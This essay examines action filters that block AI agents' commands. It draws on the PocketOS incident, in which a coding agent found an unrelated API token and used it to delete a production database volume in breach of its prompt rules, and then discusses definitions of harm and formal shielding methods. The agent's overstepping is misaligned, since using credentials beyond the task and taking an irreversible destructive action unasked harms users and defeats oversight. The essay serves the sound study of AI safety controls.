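# Action Filters for AI Agents and the Problem of Predicting Consequences

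## What an action filter does and why it seems to need foresight

An action filter is software that inspects each action an AI agent proposes and either allows or blocks it before it runs. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions, such as running commands on a computer or calling web services. Developers use filters because an agent can delete files, spend money or change a live website without a person checking first. Many sources call such a filter a "guardrail", but that word also covers written instructions to the model and undo functions.

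In most current agents, a language model receives a task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes the next step as a command. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats. The filter receives each proposed command before it runs, sometimes with part of the record, and returns a verdict. Because the filter is separate from the model, it can stop a command even when the model has not followed its instructions.

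A filter may apply act rules or outcome rules. An act rule names a kind of action, such as "never delete a storage volume" (a unit of disk space that a cloud company rents out). An outcome rule names a result, such as "never cause loss of customer data". A filter can often enforce an act rule just by reading the command. To enforce an outcome rule, it also needs a world model, which is anything that predicts how the environment will change if the agent takes a given action. A world model may be a table of known effects, a simulator, or what a language model has learned about computers and businesses from its training text.

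Rules of either kind limit what the agent may do, whatever its task. Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the standard case: one may not kill an unoffending person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three. An action filter is an attempt to build the same form of limit into software. It stops this agent from taking certain actions, however much they would help with the task and even if they would prevent greater data loss elsewhere.

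Filters appeal to developers because they seem to require much less than solving the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that do what people want or ought to want. Solving that problem directly would mean producing an agent with the right goals. With a filter, developers could leave the agent's goals as they are and block the worst actions it might take in pursuit of them. It is less clear whether they can do that without first solving a good part of the alignment problem, and an accident from April 2026 shows where the difficulty arises.

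### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depended on. A little over thirty hours later, the founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

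The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request with the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, and Railway's system deleted the volume. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds.

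The production database and its backups were both on that volume. The latest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect their cars from firms that no longer had a record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Early coverage treated the loss as permanent. Techzine, for example, reported that data from the past few months "could not be fully recovered". *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a later post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, states that the company has recovered the database and that the customer is running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April message in which Crane relays news of the recovery from Railway's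 chief executive. The harm was days of interruption and a great deal of emergency manual work. Neither side has since reported any permanent loss, though the claim that all the data was recovered relies on Railway's account.

PocketOS's agent had rules. When Crane asked it for an explanation, the model generated text that quoted one of them, a ban on destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them (git is the program programmers use to keep successive versions of their code). A model's explanation of its past behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane adds that the rules in the text are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with his company's own. These rules were part of the prompt, the text that the model receives, and no separate component enforced them. Crane concludes that such instructions are advisory and that enforcement has to happen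 somewhere else.

But a filter that enforced the git rule to the letter would have let the deletion through, because a request to Railway is not a git command. Deleting a volume is arguably the sort of thing the rule was meant to prevent, and the model itself wrote that the deletion was far worse than a forced overwrite of code. The two actions are alike in their results, since both destroy something that may be impossible to recover. A filter could recognise that similarity only if it had some idea of what the request to Railway would do.

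### What the request did not show

A filter between the agent and Railway could instead have enforced the outcome rule "never cause loss of customer data". It would have received a web address, a token, the word `volumeDelete` and an identifier that begins with 3d2c42fb. To make the right decision for the right reason, it would have needed most of the following.

| Question | Answer in this case | Where the answer lay |
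|---|---|---|
| Which environment did the volume serve? | Production, although the task was in staging | In Railway's records, probably one further query away |
| What was on it? | Current reservations and customer records | On the volume itself, and with PocketOS's staff |
| Would the backups survive? | The ones on the volume would not | In Railway's documentation |
| Was there a recent copy elsewhere? | None that PocketOS knew of | With PocketOS, and in part only with Railway |
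| Could anyone undo the deletion? | Not by any route open to the customer | In documentation that later events contradicted |
| What did the token permit? | Everything in the account | In the account's settings; its owner did not know |
| Had anyone asked for the deletion? | No | In the user's instructions |
| Who would suffer? | Rental firms and people waiting for cars | In general knowledge of PocketOS's business |

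Some of these answers were easy to find. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in a particular environment and lists a query that returns an instance's details, so a filter that could run its own queries might have discovered that the identifier belonged to production. Railway's *Backups* includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A filter would have had to read that line, or already have the fact in its world model, and connect it with a request that did not mention backups.

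The token is a harder case because Crane and Abdelwahab still describe it differently. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token gave access to the whole account. Crane had not known that, so he would have given the wrong answer if a filter had prompted him beforehand.

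Even the best available sources were misleading about whether the deletion could be undone. Railway's documentation warned that the request would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had asked for help after deleting a production volume by the same route (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the company's dashboard. A careful filter would therefore have forecast permanent loss for PocketOS, but Railway recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site backups against disasters whether or not the customer has set up any, and the old API route made the backups look unavailable when it deleted the volume. The filter would still have been right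 to block the request, since several days without records is enough harm to justify blocking it, but it would have overestimated the damage.

The filter also has to put the facts together in the right order. Deleting the volume removes the database files, so the booking software has no recent reservations to show, and a rental firm cannot tell who is standing at the counter. A prediction's horizon is the number of steps ahead it reaches. With a horizon of one step, the filter would predict only that a volume disappears, which also happens when someone deletes a disk that nobody needs.

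People do delete such disks. In the thread by antjanlaban, a database would not start because two volumes were assigned to the same place in the file system. Deleting one of them was a sensible repair, but the customer chose the wrong one. The same instruction with the other volume's identifier might have solved the problem. In another thread on Railway's forum, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user had moved a database to another region and wanted to remove the old volume, which no service was using but Railway was still billing for. This user also sent `volumeDelete`, the instruction that took PocketOS offline. The system reported success, but the volume was not deleted.

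The legal commentator on Mondaq and a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* see the accident as a failure of access control, and Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Controls like these might have prevented the harm without predicting what this particular request would do, which makes them a different kind of remedy from a filter that judges each action by its results.

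### Two ways for a filter to be wrong

A filter can let a harmful action through, which is a false negative, or block a harmless one, which is a false positive. The three `volumeDelete` requests show why it is hard to avoid both. Let *x* be everything the filter receives about a proposed action, including anything it looks up, and let *p* be the share of cases with the same *x* in which the action would do harm. For that *x*, always allowing the action gives an error rate of *p*, always blocking it gives 1 − *p*, and choosing at random gives a rate somewhere between the two. The lowest error rate any filter can reach on that input is therefore the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. To do better, the filter needs additional information that distinguishes the live database from the abandoned disk.

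The two errors are rarely equally serious. Wrongly blocking a deletion may delay a developer by a few minutes, while wrongly allowing one may destroy a company's records. If *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the severity of the harm, and *B* the severity of a needless block, the filter should block whenever *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm is a thousand times as severe as the needless block, that threshold is about one in a thousand. Such a low threshold makes a block much easier to justify, but the filter still has to estimate *p*, and estimating *H* requires forecasting how far the damage will spread.

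An action filter should be judged on its false positives as well as its false negatives, because a filter that blocks everything has no false negatives. Such a filter would have saved PocketOS's database, and it would stop any agent from causing harm by acting. But the agent would also never finish a task, so its owner could get the same safety for less money by not running it. A filter that allows everything has no false positives, but it prevents no harm.

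False positives matter even short of these extremes, because harmful commands are rare. If an agent proposes 10,000 commands, ten of them harmful, a filter that misses one harmful command in ten and blocks one harmless command in a hundred will stop nine harmful commands and about a hundred harmless ones. A developer who gets about eleven false alarms for every real one has a strong reason to switch the filter off. To count as reliable, a filter therefore has to keep both kinds of error rare across the range of work that people want the agent to do.

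### The argument in four premises

With reliability understood in that way, the case for thinking that a filter needs foresight, and a good deal besides, runs as follows.

1. A filter prevents a harm only by blocking, beforehand, the action that would cause it.
2. To do so without blocking everything, it must tell actions apart by their consequences.
3. In an open environment, that takes broad understanding of the world.
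4. A system that has this understanding, a right standard of harm, and truthful application of both has solved much of the alignment problem.

If all four hold, reliable filtering in an open environment presupposes much of what the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

The first premise is that a filter can only give a verdict, and must give it before anything has happened. It cannot restore a volume or rebuild a Saturday's bookings; Railway's engineers and Crane did those things afterward, by other means. The grounds for the filter's verdict must therefore be available before the harm occurs.

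The words "tell apart" in the second premise could refer to the work of the filter or of a person. The filter may tell actions apart at the moment of the request, using its own world model, or a person may have done so long before, when writing an act rule. Someone who writes "never delete a storage volume" has in effect forecast that all future deletions, taken as a class, will do enough damage to be worth forbidding. A filter can apply that rule without knowing what a volume is for, so both the foresight and the mistakes are the author's. This rule would have protected PocketOS, but it would also have blocked the removal of the abandoned disk, and it would not have covered a command that emptied the database and left the volume in place.

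The third premise is that no narrow body of knowledge will cover all the facts a filter needs in an open environment, meaning one whose states, possible actions and other actors nobody can list in advance. Chess is not open in this sense, because its rules fix every legal move and nothing outside the board affects the position. PocketOS's agent worked in an open environment, which included a cloud company that changed the effect of `volumeDelete` within days of the accident, a forgotten token in an unrelated file, and rental firms with customers on their way. The answers in the table came from technical documentation, account settings, the instructions for one task and ordinary knowledge of how people hire cars. For a different command, such as an email to a supplier or a change to a payroll file, the filter would have needed different facts, from fields that have little to do with cloud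 storage.

The fourth premise is the most complex because it combines three requirements: a suitable standard of harm, enough knowledge to predict an action's effects, and training that rewards accurate verdicts. A filter might predict every effect of the PocketOS request and still allow it because its standard of harm counted damage to hardware but not the loss of records. A filter with a better standard but a poor grasp of cloud storage would allow the request if it mistook the volume for a staging volume. A system with the knowledge and the right standard could still return a false verdict if its training had rewarded something other than accuracy. Reliable filtering seems to need all three, as would an agent that people could trust to act unsupervised.

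Such an agent would also need a disposition to act on its own judgement of harm when that conflicts with its task. A filter doesn't need this disposition because it pursues no task and only returns verdicts, which is why the premise covers only "much of" the alignment problem. How much of the problem that is depends on whether one thinks the hard part is giving a system knowledge and a sound standard or getting it to care about them.

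## Which consequences count as harm

An action filter needs a standard of harm before it predicts a command's effects, because the standard determines which effects are worth predicting. If financial loss counts as harm, the filter has to predict invoices and refunds, and if loss of privacy counts, it has to predict who will be able to read a file. Even a filter that could predict every effect would need the standard to identify which ones are harms.

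### Worse off than otherwise

The predominant standard in philosophy compares what happens to a person with what would have happened otherwise. On this view an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the idea into a formula. It needs a causal model of how actions lead to outcomes, a utility function *U* that puts a number on how good an outcome is for the person, and a default action *ā* to compare with. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x*, and outcome *y* follows. If one can list the possible outcomes, the harm is

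*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

The sum runs over every outcome *y′* that the default action might have produced, and P is the probability that it would have produced *y′*, given what actually happened. The maximum sets negative differences to zero, so cases where the person would have been worse off under the default action do not cancel cases where she would have been better off. A filter must allow or block *a* before the outcome occurs, so it would average *h* over the outcomes that *a* might produce.

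A filter's obvious default is to not run the command. In the PocketOS case, that would have left the volume and the reservations intact, and the harm is how much worse off the rental firms and their customers are than if the command had been blocked.

A medical example shows why the comparison matters. A disease kills half of the patients who get no treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug 80% of patients survive, since half of those the first drug doesn't help recover on their own. But if the default is no treatment, the first drug has an expected harm of zero and the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. Calculating this difference requires knowing what would have happened to the same patients without treatment, as well as the survival rates.

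Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it scores an action using only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Standard machine-learning objectives have this form. Their main theorem assumes only that the person's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes. It shows that, for any factual objective, some change in the environment can lead an agent that maximises the objective to do needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would have served the person at least as well in expectation, with less expected harm. Retraining the agent in the new environment does not help. Penalising deaths after the second drug more heavily does not solve the problem either, because a penalty that works in one environment will fail in another.

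The theorem establishes that such a change exists, but not how likely it is. It concerns agents that pick the highest-scoring action, so it does not cover a filter that only allows or blocks actions. Such a filter would still make a related mistake if it judged the forecast outcome without comparing it to what would happen if the action were blocked. If a database had already failed, the forecast for any repair command might include "customers have no records for the next hour", and the filter would block the repair because of a harm that would occur anyway.

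Richens and colleagues propose that the agent maximise *U* − λ*h*, where *U* is the person's utility, *h* is the harm, and λ sets how much more a harm weighs than an equal benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which they took from a meta-analysis of trials, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the benefit by 2% and the expected harm by 90%.

### Pre-emption and failing to benefit

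The simple comparison goes wrong when a second cause stands ready to do the same damage. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, so by the simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. A filter could make this mistake with a database that an outside intruder is about to wipe. If the agent proposes to delete it a minute earlier, the customers end up no worse off than they would have been, and the filter calculates a harm of zero. (If the second deletion also had to pass the filter, the filter would have to forecast its own later verdict. It would block that deletion, so the data would survive, and the first deletion would count as harmful after all.)

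Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with such cases through a more refined notion of cause. On their definition an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

When testing the second condition, we may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. One such fact is that the cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

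Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by leaving some causal paths out of the comparison. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, and they ignore the effect of Alice's theft on what Eve does. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because no principle determines which paths to leave out. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition implies harm where there is none. They imagine a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter fires. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the rival definition the officer harmed the soldier even though the soldier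 would have died either way. A filter built on that definition would tend to err towards blocking, which is usually the less serious mistake for any one command.

A definition of harm also has to deal with failures to benefit someone. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions avoid calling this harm through their choice of default. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to give nothing, and for Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is Robin's utility without the clubs. The default changes if Robin has paid for the clubs and Batman is the shop assistant. It also changes with custom. A diner who leaves no tip arguably harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects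 one. The causes, effects and utilities are the same in both restaurants, so even a perfect causal model would not be enough for a filter to identify which diner does harm. The filter would also need information about what people owe each other and what they may expect.

A filter would miss some failures to benefit, however it defined harm. Suppose a company relies on an agent to make nightly backups and the agent stops making them. The company has a right to expect those backups, so the omission may well count as harm on either definition. But the filter receives only proposed actions, so it has nothing to inspect when the agent fails to act.

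The two definitions also need a list of alternatives. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds but is designed to give its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. It steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less than hitting the other car would have. If the only alternative was doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If that option belongs on the list, the car strictly harmed him. The choice of alternatives also matters when an action filter evaluates an agent's proposal to wipe an infected server. The wipe does good compared with letting the infection spread, but it destroys data needlessly compared with disconnecting the server, which the agent did not propose.

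Later events can also affect whether an action counts as harm. Richens and colleagues point out that if Alice steals from Bob's account and Eve replaces the money, Bob is back at his default level, and the rival definition no longer counts the theft as harm. By the same reasoning, PocketOS's missing reservations stopped counting as harm when Railway restored them, leaving only the days of disruption. Neither group claims that its formula determines the default, so whoever writes the filter has to choose it. Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about the default, and regard that as a strength of their definition because it shows where the disagreement lies.

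### The paralysis argument

Even if someone settled all this and the filter could foresee every consequence of every command, a rule against causing harm might still forbid nearly everything. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) give a reason to think so in *The Paralysis Argument*, published in a journal in 2021. Their argument, which is about people, runs as follows.

1. Many ordinary acts change who will exist. A drive to the supermarket delays other drivers slightly, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg.
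2. The people who exist as a result go on to harm and benefit many others, for instance by causing or preventing fatal road accidents, and so do their descendants.
3. Nobody has more reason to expect benefits than harms among these distant effects.
4. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit.
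5. The reason to provide a benefit is no stronger than the reason to allow one.
6. The distant effects are so numerous that they outweigh the foreseeable ones.

It follows that one should do as little as possible, so that the distant consequences are things one allows and not things one does. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to put pressure on the fourth premise, which most opponents of consequentialism accept. (Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right.)

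The penalty that Richens and colleagues propose gives the same result if one adds up harms and benefits over everyone affected. Compared with doing nothing, an act with expected benefit *b* and expected harm *h* scores *b* − (1 + λ)*h*. If the distant effects amount to 100 units of benefit and 100 of harm, the score is −100λ, which is negative for any λ above zero and falls further as the chain of effects grows. A foreseeable benefit of one or two units cannot make up for that. A filter that predicted every effect and enforced a strict ban on harm would be harsher still, since it would block any act that harmed even one person anywhere in the chain.

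Some replies depend on people being unable to foresee the effects of their acts. James Lenman holds that effects no conscientious person could foresee do not bear on whether an act is permissible. Another reply is that everyone could accept the drive to the supermarket beforehand, since it is as likely to help any given person as to hurt them. Neither reply would work for a filter with complete foresight, because it could predict who would be harmed. Its developer would have to make it disregard some of its predictions, perhaps by judging each command on what a careful person could have predicted. MacAskill and Mogensen reject the second reply for people too. They describe a self-driving ambulance that will not brake for a pedestrian if running him over would save more patients on board. Buying it might improve every resident's chances of survival, but buying it still seems wrong.

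Other replies narrow what counts as doing harm. One is that a person may not count as doing harm if the chain leading to it passes through someone else's free choice. A filter could then stop tracing effects at the next human decision, and it would allow most emails and database repairs. But it would also allow an agent to sell weapons to a dictator, MacAskill and Mogensen's counterexample, or to post customers' card numbers where thieves will find them. Fiona Woollard's theory counts a person as doing harm only if every link in the chain meets certain conditions, and a long chain will probably contain a link that does not. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a stage magician's box full of unknown machinery. If pressing its button kills someone in the front row, they argue, the person who pressed it has killed, however the machinery works. A filter with complete foresight could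 inspect each link, so Woollard's conditions might excuse some commands that nobody could excuse without seeing the links.

Under the counterfactual definition, the filter could leave out anyone who exists because of the command, since that person would not have been better off without it. But MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an act also owed their existence to it, so the filter would still find people harmed by the command over centuries.

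Another objection is that a person can also do harm by keeping still. If an earthquake throws a man on top of a woman who will suffocate unless he moves, he kills her by lying there. This would be worse than paralysis for a filter, because if blocking an action can count as doing harm, approving and blocking may both break the ban, leaving no permissible option. MacAskill and Mogensen treat the earthquake as an unusual case and think that inactivity normally counts as allowing harm rather than doing it.

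Their preferred solution is to accept that an act may be permissible if it aims to improve the very long-term future, because its expected benefits are then on the same scale as the distant harms. A filter based on this view would let an agent work on preventing pandemics but stop it from fixing a car rental booking system.

### Cluelessness

In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), Lenman used his point about foresight as an objection to consequentialism. If only outcomes matter, and nearly all of an act's outcomes are hidden, nobody knows which acts are right. A filter meant to allow any action that does more good than harm overall could not identify those actions without complete foresight.

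One answer is that unknown effects cancel out. If a distant death is as likely to follow from allowing a command as from blocking it, it counts equally on both sides, and the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, argues similarly that high but invisible stakes leave ordinary judgements of expected value unchanged. Hilary Greaves limits the answer to "simple" cases, where there is no reason to expect the hidden effects to go one way or the other. In "complex" cases there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes that the two can be told apart, and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. In *Clues for consequentialists*, Joanna Burch-Brown replies to Lenman with the statistical argument that even if single acts are unpredictable,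 certain patterns of action tend to have better results, and people have good reason to follow them. That would favour act rules, which rest on a judgement about a whole class of actions.

Hidden harms and benefits cancel out only if they have equal weight. A constraint gives harm more weight, so equal amounts of hidden harm and benefit leave a negative balance, and the paralysis argument applies again. A filter that enforces a constraint therefore needs a cut-off beyond which effects do not count, even if the filter can predict them well.

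### How much risk a ban allows

A rule against any command that might cause harm would forbid every command, so the rule must specify how probable the harm has to be. The filter's designers should also decide whether a risk is itself a harm. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without him noticing. If being at risk harmed the pedestrian, then a filter that allows a reckless deletion has made an error even when the data survives. Otherwise, allowing that deletion counts as correct, and the filter's measured error rate is lower.

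"Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006) raised a problem for any absolute prohibition with a probability threshold. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. An absolute rule forbids killing the innocent, but nobody can be sure whether he is innocent or means to kill. Suppose the rule applies when the chance of innocence is above 5%. The chance that this skier is innocent is 4%, so the rule permits the shot. On another slope, a second skier threatens ten other people. The chance that he is innocent is also 4%, independently of the first, so the rule permits that shot too. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

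An agent takes many small risks of this kind. If each of 10,000 commands has one chance in ten thousand of destroying customer data, a filter with a 5% threshold will allow all of them, and the chance of at least one loss is about 63%.

The threshold could instead apply to the whole series. With a limit of 5%, the filter would allow 512 such commands and block the next, even though that command was no more dangerous than the first. Whether the filter blocked a command would also depend on what counts as one series, which might be a task, a day or the agent's entire period of use.

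In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Jackson and Smith by applying the constraint to each potential victim separately. On their view, one may shoot both skiers because neither has more than a 4% chance of being innocent and killed. A filter that did this would track risk separately for each customer. A case that MacAskill and Mogensen use against Lenman is also a problem for this approach. Someone is about to press a button whose chance of killing one person is just below the threshold, and then learns that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Surely she should reconsider, but a limit on individual risk gives her no reason to, because each of the million faces the same risk as the one person did.

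A defender of the absolute rule can also accept the result and deny that permission to do each of two things implies permission to do both. This position is coherent for someone considering both actions in advance. But a filter usually receives the second command after the first has run, so it would also need a rule for whether past risks still count.

The remaining answer gives up the absolute prohibition. MacAskill and Mogensen, following Seth Lazar, weigh each possible outcome by its probability and by how strongly moral reasons count against it, with extra weight for harm that the agent does. The probability threshold for blocking an act then falls as the stakes rise, as with the one-in-a-thousand threshold for a deletion, so a risk of a million deaths is no longer treated like the same risk of one. Two acts with independent effects no longer conflict, because if each is worth its risk,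 so is doing both. Beckers and colleagues argue, however, that one should not always simply sum the probability-weighted harms to different people. A larger problem is that, with enough expected benefit, the filter would have to allow even a deletion that was certain to do harm, which is the kind of trade Nozick's side constraints are meant to rule out.

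## Filters that have a complete model of their environment

Suppose someone has defined harm in a specification, an explicit statement of which states of the world are forbidden. The filter then only has to predict which actions lead to those states. This is easiest when it has a complete model of its environment, covering every state, every available action and everything each action might do. For filters with such a model, computer scientists have proved that no forbidden state will ever occur. But the proofs apply only to the modeled environment, which may differ from the real one.

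### Harm constraints in a planner

An early attempt, *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), describes a hypothetical accident much like the one at PocketOS. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and Weld and Etzioni wanted agents to put avoiding harm ahead of obeying orders.

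They worked with planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal, and added two kinds of constraint. A `dont-disturb` constraint names a condition *C* that the agent must not make false. For the disk, *C* is that a file either still exists or has a copy on tape. If *W*₀ is the state of the world when the user gives the order, and *W*ⱼ is its state after the agent's *j*th action, a plan satisfies the constraint when, for every file and every *j*,

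if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *W*ⱼ.

The agent does not have to repair violations that existed before it started, but it must not add any. It refuses an order that it can carry out only by breaking a `dont-disturb` constraint. Under a `restore` constraint, the agent should put things back when it has finished, for instance by recompressing a file it had to open, unless this conflicts with the order.

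Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each listed effect of the action with each `dont-disturb` constraint. Deleting `paper.tex` conflicts with one of these constraints if the file has no copy on tape. The planner can ignore such a conflict if the effect was already true at the start, but here the file still exists. If an action does damage only under some condition, the planner can make sure the condition is false, but deletion always removes the file. The planner must therefore either copy the file to tape first or give up on the deletion and look for another way to free space. An action filter that can only allow or block actions could not add the copying step, so it would block the deletion.

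Weld and Etzioni considered making the agent prove that each action was harmless, but found this computationally intractable. Their own method is faster because it assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has one fully predictable result. The person who describes an action must also list all its effects.

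The assumption that nothing else changes also avoids a problem in defining harm. Weld and Etzioni compare the world with how it was at the start, while Richens and colleagues compare it with how it would have been without the action. The two comparisons give the same answer if the world stays still when the agent does nothing, but they may differ in a business that takes new bookings every hour.

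To stop the PocketOS deletion, this planner would have needed a description of `volumeDelete` stating that deleting a volume also deletes the backups on it. Without that statement, the planner would have counted those backups as surviving copies and allowed the request. Weld and Etzioni end by asking how to weaken the assumptions of "a static world and complete information".

### Computing a shield

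A shield is an action filter that a program computes from a formal model of the environment and a formal safety rule. The model can include changes the agent doesn't cause and actions with more than one possible result. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed a way to compute shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Without a shield, such an agent may break a safety rule many times before learning to follow it, because it has to try actions to find out what they do.

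A smaller version of their running example, a hot-water tank, shows how the method works. The tank overflows at level 10. An open valve raises the level by 1 or 2 in each step, and a closed valve never raises it. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three steps, because frequent switching wears it out. A filter that looks only one step ahead would allow opening the valve at any level up to 7, since the level would be at most 9 after that step. But three steps add at least 3, so opening the valve at level 7 makes an overflow certain.

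Computing a shield starts with an abstraction, a simplified model that must include everything the real environment might do but can omit details that don't affect safety. For the tank, the abstraction contains the level and the two possible rises. It doesn't need to include how much energy the heater uses, even if saving energy is the agent's whole task.

The designer also writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language *G* means "at every step" and *X* means "at the next step". The rule for the tank is

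*G*(level < 10) ∧ *G*((closed ∧ *X* open) → (*XX* open ∧ *XXX* open)).

The first part forbids an overflow. The second part requires the valve, once opened, to stay open for at least three steps. The method handles only rules that, if broken, are broken at a definite moment, such as "Never lose customer data." It can't handle "Reply to every customer eventually," because a missing reply could always still come later.

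A standard algorithm turns the rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that follows events and moves to an error state as soon as one breaks the rule. The tank's automaton tracks whether the valve is closed, must stay open for two more steps, must stay open for one more, or may close.

The program then combines the automaton with the abstraction to form a two-player game, in which the system sets the valve and the environment chooses how far the level rises. With four valve conditions and ten levels from 0 to 9, the game has 40 states plus the error state, and the environment wins if the game reaches the error state. Because the environment is an opponent, the system has to be able to handle a rise of 2 at every step, even if such a rise is rare.

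The program solves the game backwards. It first removes the states from which the environment can cause an error in the next step, whatever the system does. These are levels 8 and 9 when the valve still has to stay open. It then removes the states from which the environment can force the game into one of these, which are levels 6 and 7 when the valve has to stay open for two more steps. No others need removing, because the system can leave a closed valve closed and can close one that is free to close. The 34 remaining states are the winning region, from which the system can always follow the rule. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are inside that region.

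| Valve | Levels in the winning region | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 to 9 | Keeping it closed; opening it at levels 0 to 3 |
| Open, two more steps required | 0 to 5 | Leaving it open |
| Open, one more step required | 0 to 7 | Leaving it open |
| Open, free to close | 0 to 9 | Closing it; leaving it open at levels 0 to 7 |

If the agent opens the valve at level 3, the level is at most 5 with two steps to go, which is inside the winning region. If it opens the valve at level 4, the level could reach 6, which is outside. So the shield allows opening the valve only at level 3 or below, while the filter that looked one step ahead allowed it up to level 7. When the agent proposes an action, the shield only has to look up the current state, because the program did all the predicting when it computed the table.

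Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and may lose up to a litre per second. The tank must not run dry, and its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game they use to compute the filter, which they call a shield, has 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, and opens the valve itself when the level gets too low. A filter that could only block actions could not keep the tank from running dry, because a nearly empty tank will run dry if the agent does nothing. Their shields therefore either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

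Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment matches the abstraction, an agent using one of these shields never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, allowing that action would create a risk of breaking the rule that no later choice could remove.

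### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the three settings for which they report timings. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls or, in one of them, another moving agent. Only unshielded robots ended up with negative rewards. A car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but was not allowed to surface when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance. In a simulated water tank, agents with and without a shield both learned an optimal policy, but the shielded ones learned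 it much faster.

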